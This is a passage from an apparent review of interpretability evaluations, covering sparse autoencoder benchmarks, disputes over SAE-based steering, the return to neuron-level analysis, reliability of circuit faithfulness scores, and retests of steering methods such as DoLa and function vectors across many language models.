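Results also depend on dictionary size. As the number of features grew from 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and the clarity of individual features generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also became worse at removing spurious correlations, but Matryoshka generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split a broad concept into many narrow features, so no small group of features captures it. The decline persisted when they varied how many features they switched off, so it was not merely due to switching off a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary.

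The designs ranked similarly by reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma, but metrics based on labeled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear there. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's abilities. The metrics depend on clear internal representations of spelling, professions and demographics, which a model with 160 million parameters may lack.

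If they are right, the Pythia result resembles the one for Gemma's carry variable, because both tests require something the model lacks. The Pythia result would then be no reason to avoid Matryoshka SAEs on larger models. But Pythia and Gemma also differ in architecture and training data, and some of the metrics are noisy. Two models are too few to tell whether size is the cause, so the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs could still be partly specific to Gemma.

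*SAEBench* also complicates MIB's comparison of SAEs with plain dimensions. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed only a few units for detecting a concept, all the SAEs clearly beat the model's own dimensions, which scored 0.65. In MIB, the mask can select any number of dimensions, so a concept can be spread over hundreds of them without penalty. SAEs may therefore be better for finding one readable unit per concept, even though they are no better for changing a variable by swapping.

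### The dispute over steering

SAE features can also serve as steering vectors, but researchers disagree about how well they work. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods at two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so in principle the SAE had a matching feature for every concept.

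A language model judged each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Strong steering often fails this test because the concept takes over the response and the text stops answering the question.

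Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. The only activation-based method that came close was ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept to both detect and steer. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, was among the best. SAEs were uncompetitive on both tests. The trained directions had an advantage because they learned from 144 labeled examples per concept, while the SAE features came with descriptions written by a language model.

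Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underrated SAEs. They also used Gemma-2 9B and Gemma Scope, but chose and labeled the features differently. Their labels are tags, such as "baseball", that users give to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for a feature that is active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. They dropped rare tags, dropped features that scored low on a measure of steering ability, and then kept the 50 best matches.

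On several of the forums, features chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its authors call the work a partial rebuttal.

Both studies used a model of the same size and family, so the SAEs' improvement must come from the setup. The choice of features seems to account for much of it. When Jørgensen and Hansen took 100 random features with their published descriptions, they got roughly the same poor result as Wu and colleagues. Features chosen by their procedure did better than random ones, even with the published descriptions. Sparsity made little difference, although Jørgensen and Hansen used much sparser SAEs than the earlier study.

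They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, using 20 responses at every setting. They say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they sampled ten instructions for each concept and picked the best strength on half of them, which could mean they chose a separate strength for each concept, so it is hard to tell how much this difference matters.

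The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than the one with prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their own Stack Exchange tags and instructions, but they took LoRA's score from the earlier study, which used different concepts. Their tags were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than in that study. A fair test would run LoRA and difference-in-means on the same tags. SAE steering nearly matched prompting at including the concept, so most of its remaining deficit must come from fluency or following the instruction.

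The reply changes the practical advice on choosing a tool more than it changes the ranking. An arbitrary SAE feature with an automatic description is a poor steering vector, but a carefully selected one can be good. Selecting it requires labeled text, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE instead of a trained direction. Both studies used only Gemma-2, so neither shows where SAEs would rank on another model family.

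### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because individual MLP neurons seemed impossible to interpret. An MLP neuron is a hidden unit whose activation scales a fixed vector, which the MLP layer adds to the token's running vector. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

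In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view came from unrepresentative models and weak tools. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports similar results for much larger models such as Kimi K3.

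These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. Cammarata cites two studies from 2023: in one, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The older results may partly reflect the models studied. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier, with modern architectural improvements but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. If so, the poor results for neurons in early models were a bad guide to later models.

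Cammarata notes that the exact percentages depend on judgments about the threshold for weak activations and about what counts as one thing. A more lenient definition makes any network look cleaner.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, because the password cracker is called John the Ripper. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to add different concepts on different occasions.

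Interpretable neurons are not necessarily better tools than SAEs or trained directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes one direct comparison, finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Wu and colleagues also found that labels gave an advantage in detection.

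The most detailed evidence comes from a single model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, and passages on closely related topics would make it harder.

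inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons fell as models grew, but the number rose.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
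|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, while Qwen3.6 needs 7.8%. Part of that gap exists because Tigges and colleagues excluded one Qwen3.6 expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Qwen3.6 needs 12% of its active neurons.

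Whether larger models are cleaner therefore depends on the measure. The falling share supports the view that each neuron is more selective, but explaining one prediction in full requires reading about 20 times as many neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The study measured only sparsity, so it doesn't show whether neurons in the other models are as easy to describe as Qwen's. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

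## Whether the scores behind the rankings can be trusted

A method can fall in a ranking because it works worse on the new model or task, because the score is noisy, or because the score measures the wrong thing. Several groups have tested the scores using circuits and SAEs whose quality they could check in another way.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the worse of two equally large circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They call such a pair misranked. They computed faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where 0 means identical. They judged which circuit was better by how often each gave the same answer as the full model on 100 held-out prompts. For the end-year task, Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead.

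The circuits came from four discovery methods, each run with 30 random seeds per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask. Three of the four tasks used GPT-2 small, and the fourth used a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each of three replacements for the activations outside a circuit: activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, and zeros. The last column gives the average loss in held-out agreement from choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score in a misranked pair.

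| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Replacing KL divergence with a difference in logits or in probabilities left the overall rate under resampling almost the same, at 16% to 18%.

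These rates compare circuits from the same method, so they don't measure how often faithfulness puts two methods in the wrong order. Circuits from the same method are often nearly equal in quality. In half of the misrankings under resampling, the two circuits' agreement scores differ by 0.67 points or less, and in only 36 of 959 do they differ by 5 points or more. Each agreement score is based on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, and sampling error alone could reverse many of these pairs. Small differences between circuits may also explain why EAP-IG has the highest rate. On IOI, its 30 circuits match 98% of the model's answers on average, which leaves little room for real differences. Circuits from different methods often differ more in quality, so faithfulness should misrank them less often.

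### The argument about context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit take inputs from the rest of the network, so when an experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit, they receive inputs they would not get in the normal model. Suppose a head in one circuit needs a steady background signal from an MLP layer outside it, and a head in a rival circuit does not. Zeroing the MLP layer harms only the first circuit, even if its head is the one the model uses.

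To rule out an effect of the discovery methods, the researchers also built circuits by hand, taking published circuits and replacing between one component and three quarters of them with components from outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of these circuits under resampling but 53.4% under zeroing, which is close to chance. In the pairs misranked under zeroing, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness was worse by an average of 26 points.

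However, Geng and colleagues measured held-out agreement with resampling, so it also depends on an intervention. The jump to 53.4% therefore shows that zeroing and resampling favor different circuits, but not which of them is right. A mismatch between interventions also can't explain misranking under resampling, because both scores then use resampling. The two scores still use different prompts, and KL divergence compares all the probabilities while agreement depends only on the top answer.

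In a more direct test, the researchers chose 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least 0.5 points and that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method. The other 47 paired a discovered circuit with the published or built-in circuit for the task. For each pair, the researchers tried up to 50 random selections of connections outside the circuits and restored those connections' normal activations. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the order on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

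The circuits did not change, so the replaced signals affect the order. But 50 attempts give many chances to succeed, and the study had no control. If restoring signals shifts the scores of two similar circuits unpredictably, some selections will correct a wrong order by chance, and others would reverse a correct one. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct order. Without this comparison, the result is better evidence that the order of similar circuits is fragile than that normal signals favor the better circuit.

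### Networks with built-in circuits

InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers, partly avoids the circularity because each network comes with a specified circuit. Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks. In one, the built-in circuit matches 99.9% of the network's answers. They made 30 damaged versions of this circuit by exchanging three quarters of its connections, and these matched only about 11% on average. The built-in circuit had better faithfulness than all 30 under resampling or averages, but zeroing wrongly gave it worse faithfulness than every damaged version.

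Resampling did much better, misranking the built-in circuit against an edited one in at most 9.3% of pairs in any network. The average loss never exceeded 0.34 points. These results are reassuring for MIB, which does not use zeros.

Mueller and colleagues also ran circuit-finding methods on InterpBench and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the true circuit gets a higher score than a random connection outside it, so 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, although it had the best scores for IOI on GPT-2 in the original comparison. A score that far below chance means it mostly ranked the circuit's connections below the others. This could happen if many of those connections have negative effects and the ranking depends on the sign, but the method could also have failed on this kind of network.

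In the circuits that Geng and colleagues collected, EAP-IG has the highest average held-out agreement of the four discovery methods on all ten InterpBench networks, whose mechanisms are known. Kendall's W for these rankings, calculated from the published averages, is 0.63, but it falls to 0.07 without EAP-IG, so the stability again comes from EAP-IG always ranking first. On the pretrained models, whose mechanisms are unknown, EAP-IG ranks first on only one of four tasks, IOI, and W is 0.18, lower than the 0.25 expected from unrelated rankings.

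Even so, EAP-IG would have been a safe choice. Someone who picked it for its results on InterpBench would lose at most 2.7 points of agreement on any of the four pretrained tasks, compared with the best method for that task. Edge-SP is the best method on two of those tasks, but someone who picked it would lose 12 points on IOI and 52 points on a task where GPT-2 has to produce the letters of an acronym.

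### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

Faithfulness is usually an average over prompts, and on most test tasks the model gets the large majority of prompts right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. The table shows how often four circuits made the same choice as the model when averages replaced everything outside the circuit.

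| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published IOI circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits gave the right name on most of the prompts where GPT-2 gave the wrong one, so they explain its correct answers much better than its errors.

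The comparison between methods is less clear, because EAP-IG's circuit has at least 16 times as many connections as either of the other two automated circuits. But the table shows a problem with treating higher faithfulness as better. Edge pruning has the highest faithfulness but matches the fewest of the full model's errors. CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model, and these tend to answer correctly where the model makes mistakes. In this small sample, the circuits with faithfulness closest to 1 match the most errors.

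Circuits match a model's correct answers more often than its errors, partly because models tend to make errors when two options are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can change those answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On ARC Challenge with Llama, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80% of all correct answers and 55% of errors, but only 47% of the close correct answers. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit in their table even after this adjustment.

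The missing errors are systematic. The researchers searched for attention heads that would restore them and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the published IOI circuit. On new sentences, these additions raised the share of matched errors from 14% to 75% and lowered the match on correct answers by only 0.4 points. With random additions of the same kind, the share of matched errors was 17% to 41%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with its value for the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. The original circuit omits this influence, and average faithfulness barely reflected the omission.

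### Noise in the SAE benchmark

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench. The first test ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, so any spread in the results is scoring noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by at least

t · s · √2 ≈ 2.78 × 1.41 × s ≈ 3.93s

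for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy. The value of t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City test (RAVEL), disentangling score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Concept detection, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
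| Automated feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Concept detection, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and tests whether this harms the detector for that class more than those for other classes. With 50 features, the smallest reliable difference between scores is almost as large as the score.

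Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. Scores for reconstruction, concept detection and automated descriptions improved, as they should. But scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse when measured by switching off 500 features. With the default of 10 features, spurious correlation removal still got worse for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin found a similar result on synthetic data by scoring 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and comparing each metric with how well the SAEs recovered those features. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation with recovery was 0.65 with 10 features but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 features, a perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the trained ones. For targeted probe perturbation at its default setting, the correlation was about 0. Both metrics are among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs led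 the other designs on Gemma, so the evidence for that lead is weaker than the count suggests.

A metric with low noise can still fail to detect a bad SAE. In another test, Chanin shuffled the directions that an SAE uses to reconstruct activations, so that its features no longer wrote the right information back into the model. The scores for concept detection and automated descriptions hardly changed, because they depend only on when each feature is active. The score on the city test, which changes the model's activations, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

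### Retraining and similar SAEs

The minimum differences in the table don't include the noise from retraining an SAE. To measure this noise, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. On nine of 34 scores, a different variant came first with each seed. These nine scores included single-feature concept detection and the default version of spurious correlation removal.

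That count is weak evidence by itself. With four variants and three seeds, if winners were random, each seed would have a different winner 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. Chanin's breakdown of the variance is stronger evidence. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation on only seven scores, and pure noise would almost never produce a share that large. Four of those seven are basic measures such as reconstruction error. On most of the other 27 scores, a variant can easily come first in a single training run by luck.

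Different metrics also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for four clearly different SAEs (two designs at two levels of sparsity) and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Even 0.44 is modest, given that many of the metrics are versions of one another with different settings. The order of closely matched methods on the circuit leaderboards was similarly unstable.

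### A stable score that favors the wrong SAE

Reconstruction error was one of the most stable metrics in the audit: it ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order with every seed. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning poor features. They generated artificial 768-dimensional activations, each the sum of a few feature directions from a known set of 16,384. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only when a more general feature was present. They trained five SAE designs on these activations, with five seeds at each level of sparsity.

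Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps. A benchmark that used only reconstruction would consistently rank matching pursuit SAEs first despite their poor feature recovery.

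The order of the designs mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, how often features occurred and how deep the hierarchy was. One exception was that the basic ReLU design came first at matching the true directions when the strength of each feature varied more. The results independently support the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, but the support is limited because the data contain only features that are straight directions, and include the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle.

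### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

A valid measure of one quality may still predict another poorly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the interpretability of SAEs with their usefulness for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs at six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict where it would be active. They measured usefulness with the steering score from *AXBENCH*.

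Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.30 means the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. Tau was 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 on Qwen, but with 30 SAEs per model, these differences could be due to chance. Sparsity seemed to matter more, as tau was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 for those with about 520.

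Noise in either score would also lower tau, so the true relationship may be stronger than 0.30. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, which are better for steering, the correlation fell to about 0. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore rank SAEs by steering tests rather than by how readable their features are.

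### How large a difference has to be

Chanin's formula works for any score that researchers can measure repeatedly. If they average S runs of each method, the minimum difference becomes t · s · √(2/S), which is about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, but these values don't follow from the formula.) The standard deviation s has to come from the model being tested. For spurious correlation removal with 500 features, it was 0.060 on GPT-2 small and 0.007 on Llama-3.1 8B, so the minimum differences between single runs are 0.24 and 0.03, respectively. If a method involves training, each run has to repeat the training.

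The three retraining runs of MAttr allow a rough version of the same calculation for circuits. With only three runs, t rises to 4.30 and the minimum difference between two single runs is about 6.1s, assuming the rival method is equally noisy. In node-level CPR, this is 0.06 for IOI on GPT-2, 0.7 for MCQA on Llama and 2.6 for ARC Challenge on Llama. More runs would lower these values considerably.

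Attribution methods such as EAP-IG involve no training, so their noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts. Suppose an experimenter tests two circuits on the same n prompts, and on a share d of them only one of the circuits matches the model's answer. The difference in agreement then has to exceed roughly

1.96 · √(d/n).

With 100 prompts and a d of 4%, that is 3.9 points. The typical misranking is far smaller, at 0.67 points, and reliably testing a gap that small would take more than 3,000 prompts.

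Using more prompts cannot correct a biased score. On the InterpBench network where zeroing activations ranked every damaged circuit above the true one, a larger sample would probably have given the same wrong ranking. A change in ranking is more convincing if it also appears with another reasonable way of replacing activations.

A reversal between two models also requires the gap between the methods to be large enough on both models. Exact patching's tiny lead over EAP-IG-inputs in CMD on GPT-2 may be noise, so it is safer to conclude that exact patching failed on Qwen than that the two methods swapped places. Edge pruning is a better candidate for a real reversal, since it beat EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 and lost to it on Gemma, both times by more than 1 in CPR. Even so, comparing many methods will produce some large gaps by chance. Six methods make 15 pairs per cell, or 165 pairs over MIB's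 eleven cells, and about eight of them would pass a 5% test even if all the methods were equally good.

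## Steering methods retested on dozens of language models

Most of the language-model rankings so far come from two to four models. The widest retest covers steering methods, which change a model's behavior as it runs, without retraining it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models.

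### DoLa

The purpose of DoLa is to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer and so gives next-token probabilities for that point in the network. For each new token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, and scores every candidate token x as

score(x) = log(p_final(x) / p_early(x)).

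Factual knowledge is thought to enter in the later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability between the two layers than a false one. A threshold α excludes tokens that are too unlikely.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models using the TruthfulQA and FACTOR benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one true answer highest. In FACTOR, the model has to pick the correct continuation of a news text.

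| Model | TruthfulQA, without DoLa | TruthfulQA, with DoLa | FACTOR, without DoLa | FACTOR, with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 69% | 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% | 67% |
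| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 82% | 82% |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa helped two models, hurt three and made no difference to five. Only Llama 1, the family in the original study, clearly improved on both tests. The table shows DoLa's best result over several settings, which favors the method. With α at 0.1, the original study's value, Llama 1 7B scored 0.25 on TruthfulQA, no better than without DoLa.

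Part of DoLa's original gain came from a scoring error. The original study added up DoLa's log ratios over the tokens of an answer as if they were log-probabilities. Unlike log-probabilities, these values were positive, so longer answers scored higher. On MC2, a TruthfulQA score that allows several true answers, correcting the error lowers Llama 1 7B's result from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

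Da Silva and colleagues think the method fails because its main assumption is wrong for most models. When they applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA, true and false answers both had low probabilities until the same late layer, where both rose sharply. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore does little to distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Function vectors and task vectors

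The other two methods try to capture what a model learns from examples in its prompt. Given five or ten pairs such as "France: Paris", a model will usually complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo". Both methods compress the examples into one vector, then insert it while the model reads "Japan:" without the examples.

To build a function vector, the experimenter first averages each attention head's output over many prompts, each containing ten examples. Then, in a form of activation patching, the experimenter shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, replaces one head's output with its average, and measures how much this raises the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the n heads with the largest effects. A task vector doesn't require selecting heads, because it is the model's hidden state (a token's running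 vector) at one layer, copied from a prompt with five examples.

If h is the hidden state in the prompt without examples and v is the vector, the insertion is

new h = h + λv for a function vector, where λ sets the strength, and
new h = v for a task vector.

Da Silva and colleagues tested the methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each method's accuracy at its best layer with the model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which a method reached at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

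| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |

Task vectors beat function vectors at default settings but lose to them after a search over eight head counts and eight strengths. The search itself favors function vectors, because it keeps the best of up to 64 combinations per layer on only 50 test words. An accuracy of 80% on 50 words has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the best of many settings will often look better than it is. The sets of models also differed slightly, because the task-vector tests left out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

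On average, function vectors worked better on models that had been trained further after pretraining, such as by instruction tuning, than on the base versions, while task vectors worked worse. A comparison on base models could therefore favor task vectors more than a comparison on the chat models people use. Model size also mattered, as task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

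### How many heads carry a task

Function vectors rely on the localization hypothesis that a handful of attention heads carry the information about a task. In GPT-J, which the original work studied in detail, performance stopped improving after about ten heads. Da Silva and colleagues came close to GPT-J's best result on the capitals task with only two of its 448 heads. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Someone who tested Mistral with only ten heads would conclude that function vectors don't work on it.

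The task may be spread over more heads in Mistral, or the procedure may rank some important heads too low. It scores heads one at a time, so it could underrate heads that interact, and the experimenter would then have to include many others to reach them. The number of heads needed also varied by task within a model. Translation from English usually needed 64 or 128 heads, while translation into English worked with fewer. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), researchers have to set the number by experiment, and it rises with the total number of heads in the model.

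*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found a more consistent role for these heads across 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared the heads that score highest for function vectors with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Many researchers had credited induction heads with models' ability to learn from examples.

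Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed each kind while leaving the top 2% of the other in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads.

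The order reverses when learning from context is measured instead by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By this measure, removing induction heads did more damage in the larger models. Much of the earlier evidence for induction heads used this measure, and some of it came from very small models.

The two studies are compatible because a model can depend on these heads even when a vector built from their outputs has no effect on it, for example if the model also needs signals from other components.

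### The search for a cause

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a property of the models that would explain where the methods fail. They compared numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes, vector dimensions, types of attention, activation functions and context lengths, but found no pattern.

The researchers also suspected that the late jump in answer probabilities, which undermines DoLa, came from the second stage of pretraining, when developers train many recent models on higher-quality text. They could test this only on OLMo, which had public checkpoints. The jump was already present there after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage, and the second stage changed it little. The models also differed in training data and optimization, so comparing finished models cannot isolate a single cause.

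Gemma 2 9B was an exception, possibly because its developers trained it to imitate another model's outputs. The logit lens gives the top token a probability of almost 1 even in the model's early layers. Function vectors were especially weak on the larger Gemma 2 27B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports a similar split in newer models, with function vectors working on Qwen3 but not on Gemma 3.

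### Why steering vectors fail on some behaviors

The most common steering vectors use difference-in-means. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed such vectors from answers that show a behavior and answers that don't, and tested them on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. They defined steerability as the slope of the logit difference between each question's two answers against steering strength.

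For several behaviors, steering pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. For instance, a vector could work much better when the desired answer was labeled "A" than when it was labeled "B", even though the training data was balanced between the two labels.

The same behaviors tended to be easy to steer in both models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. The rank correlation between the models was 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 when added instructions encouraged or discouraged the behavior.

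Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. The researchers tried seven kinds of training prompt, and none clearly beat the others, although the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. Steering worked best when the activation differences for individual examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering direction.

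Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, successfully extended this result to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻),

where μ is the steering vector and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behavior. Over 38 datasets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76 for all models together and between 0.69 and 0.82 for each model.

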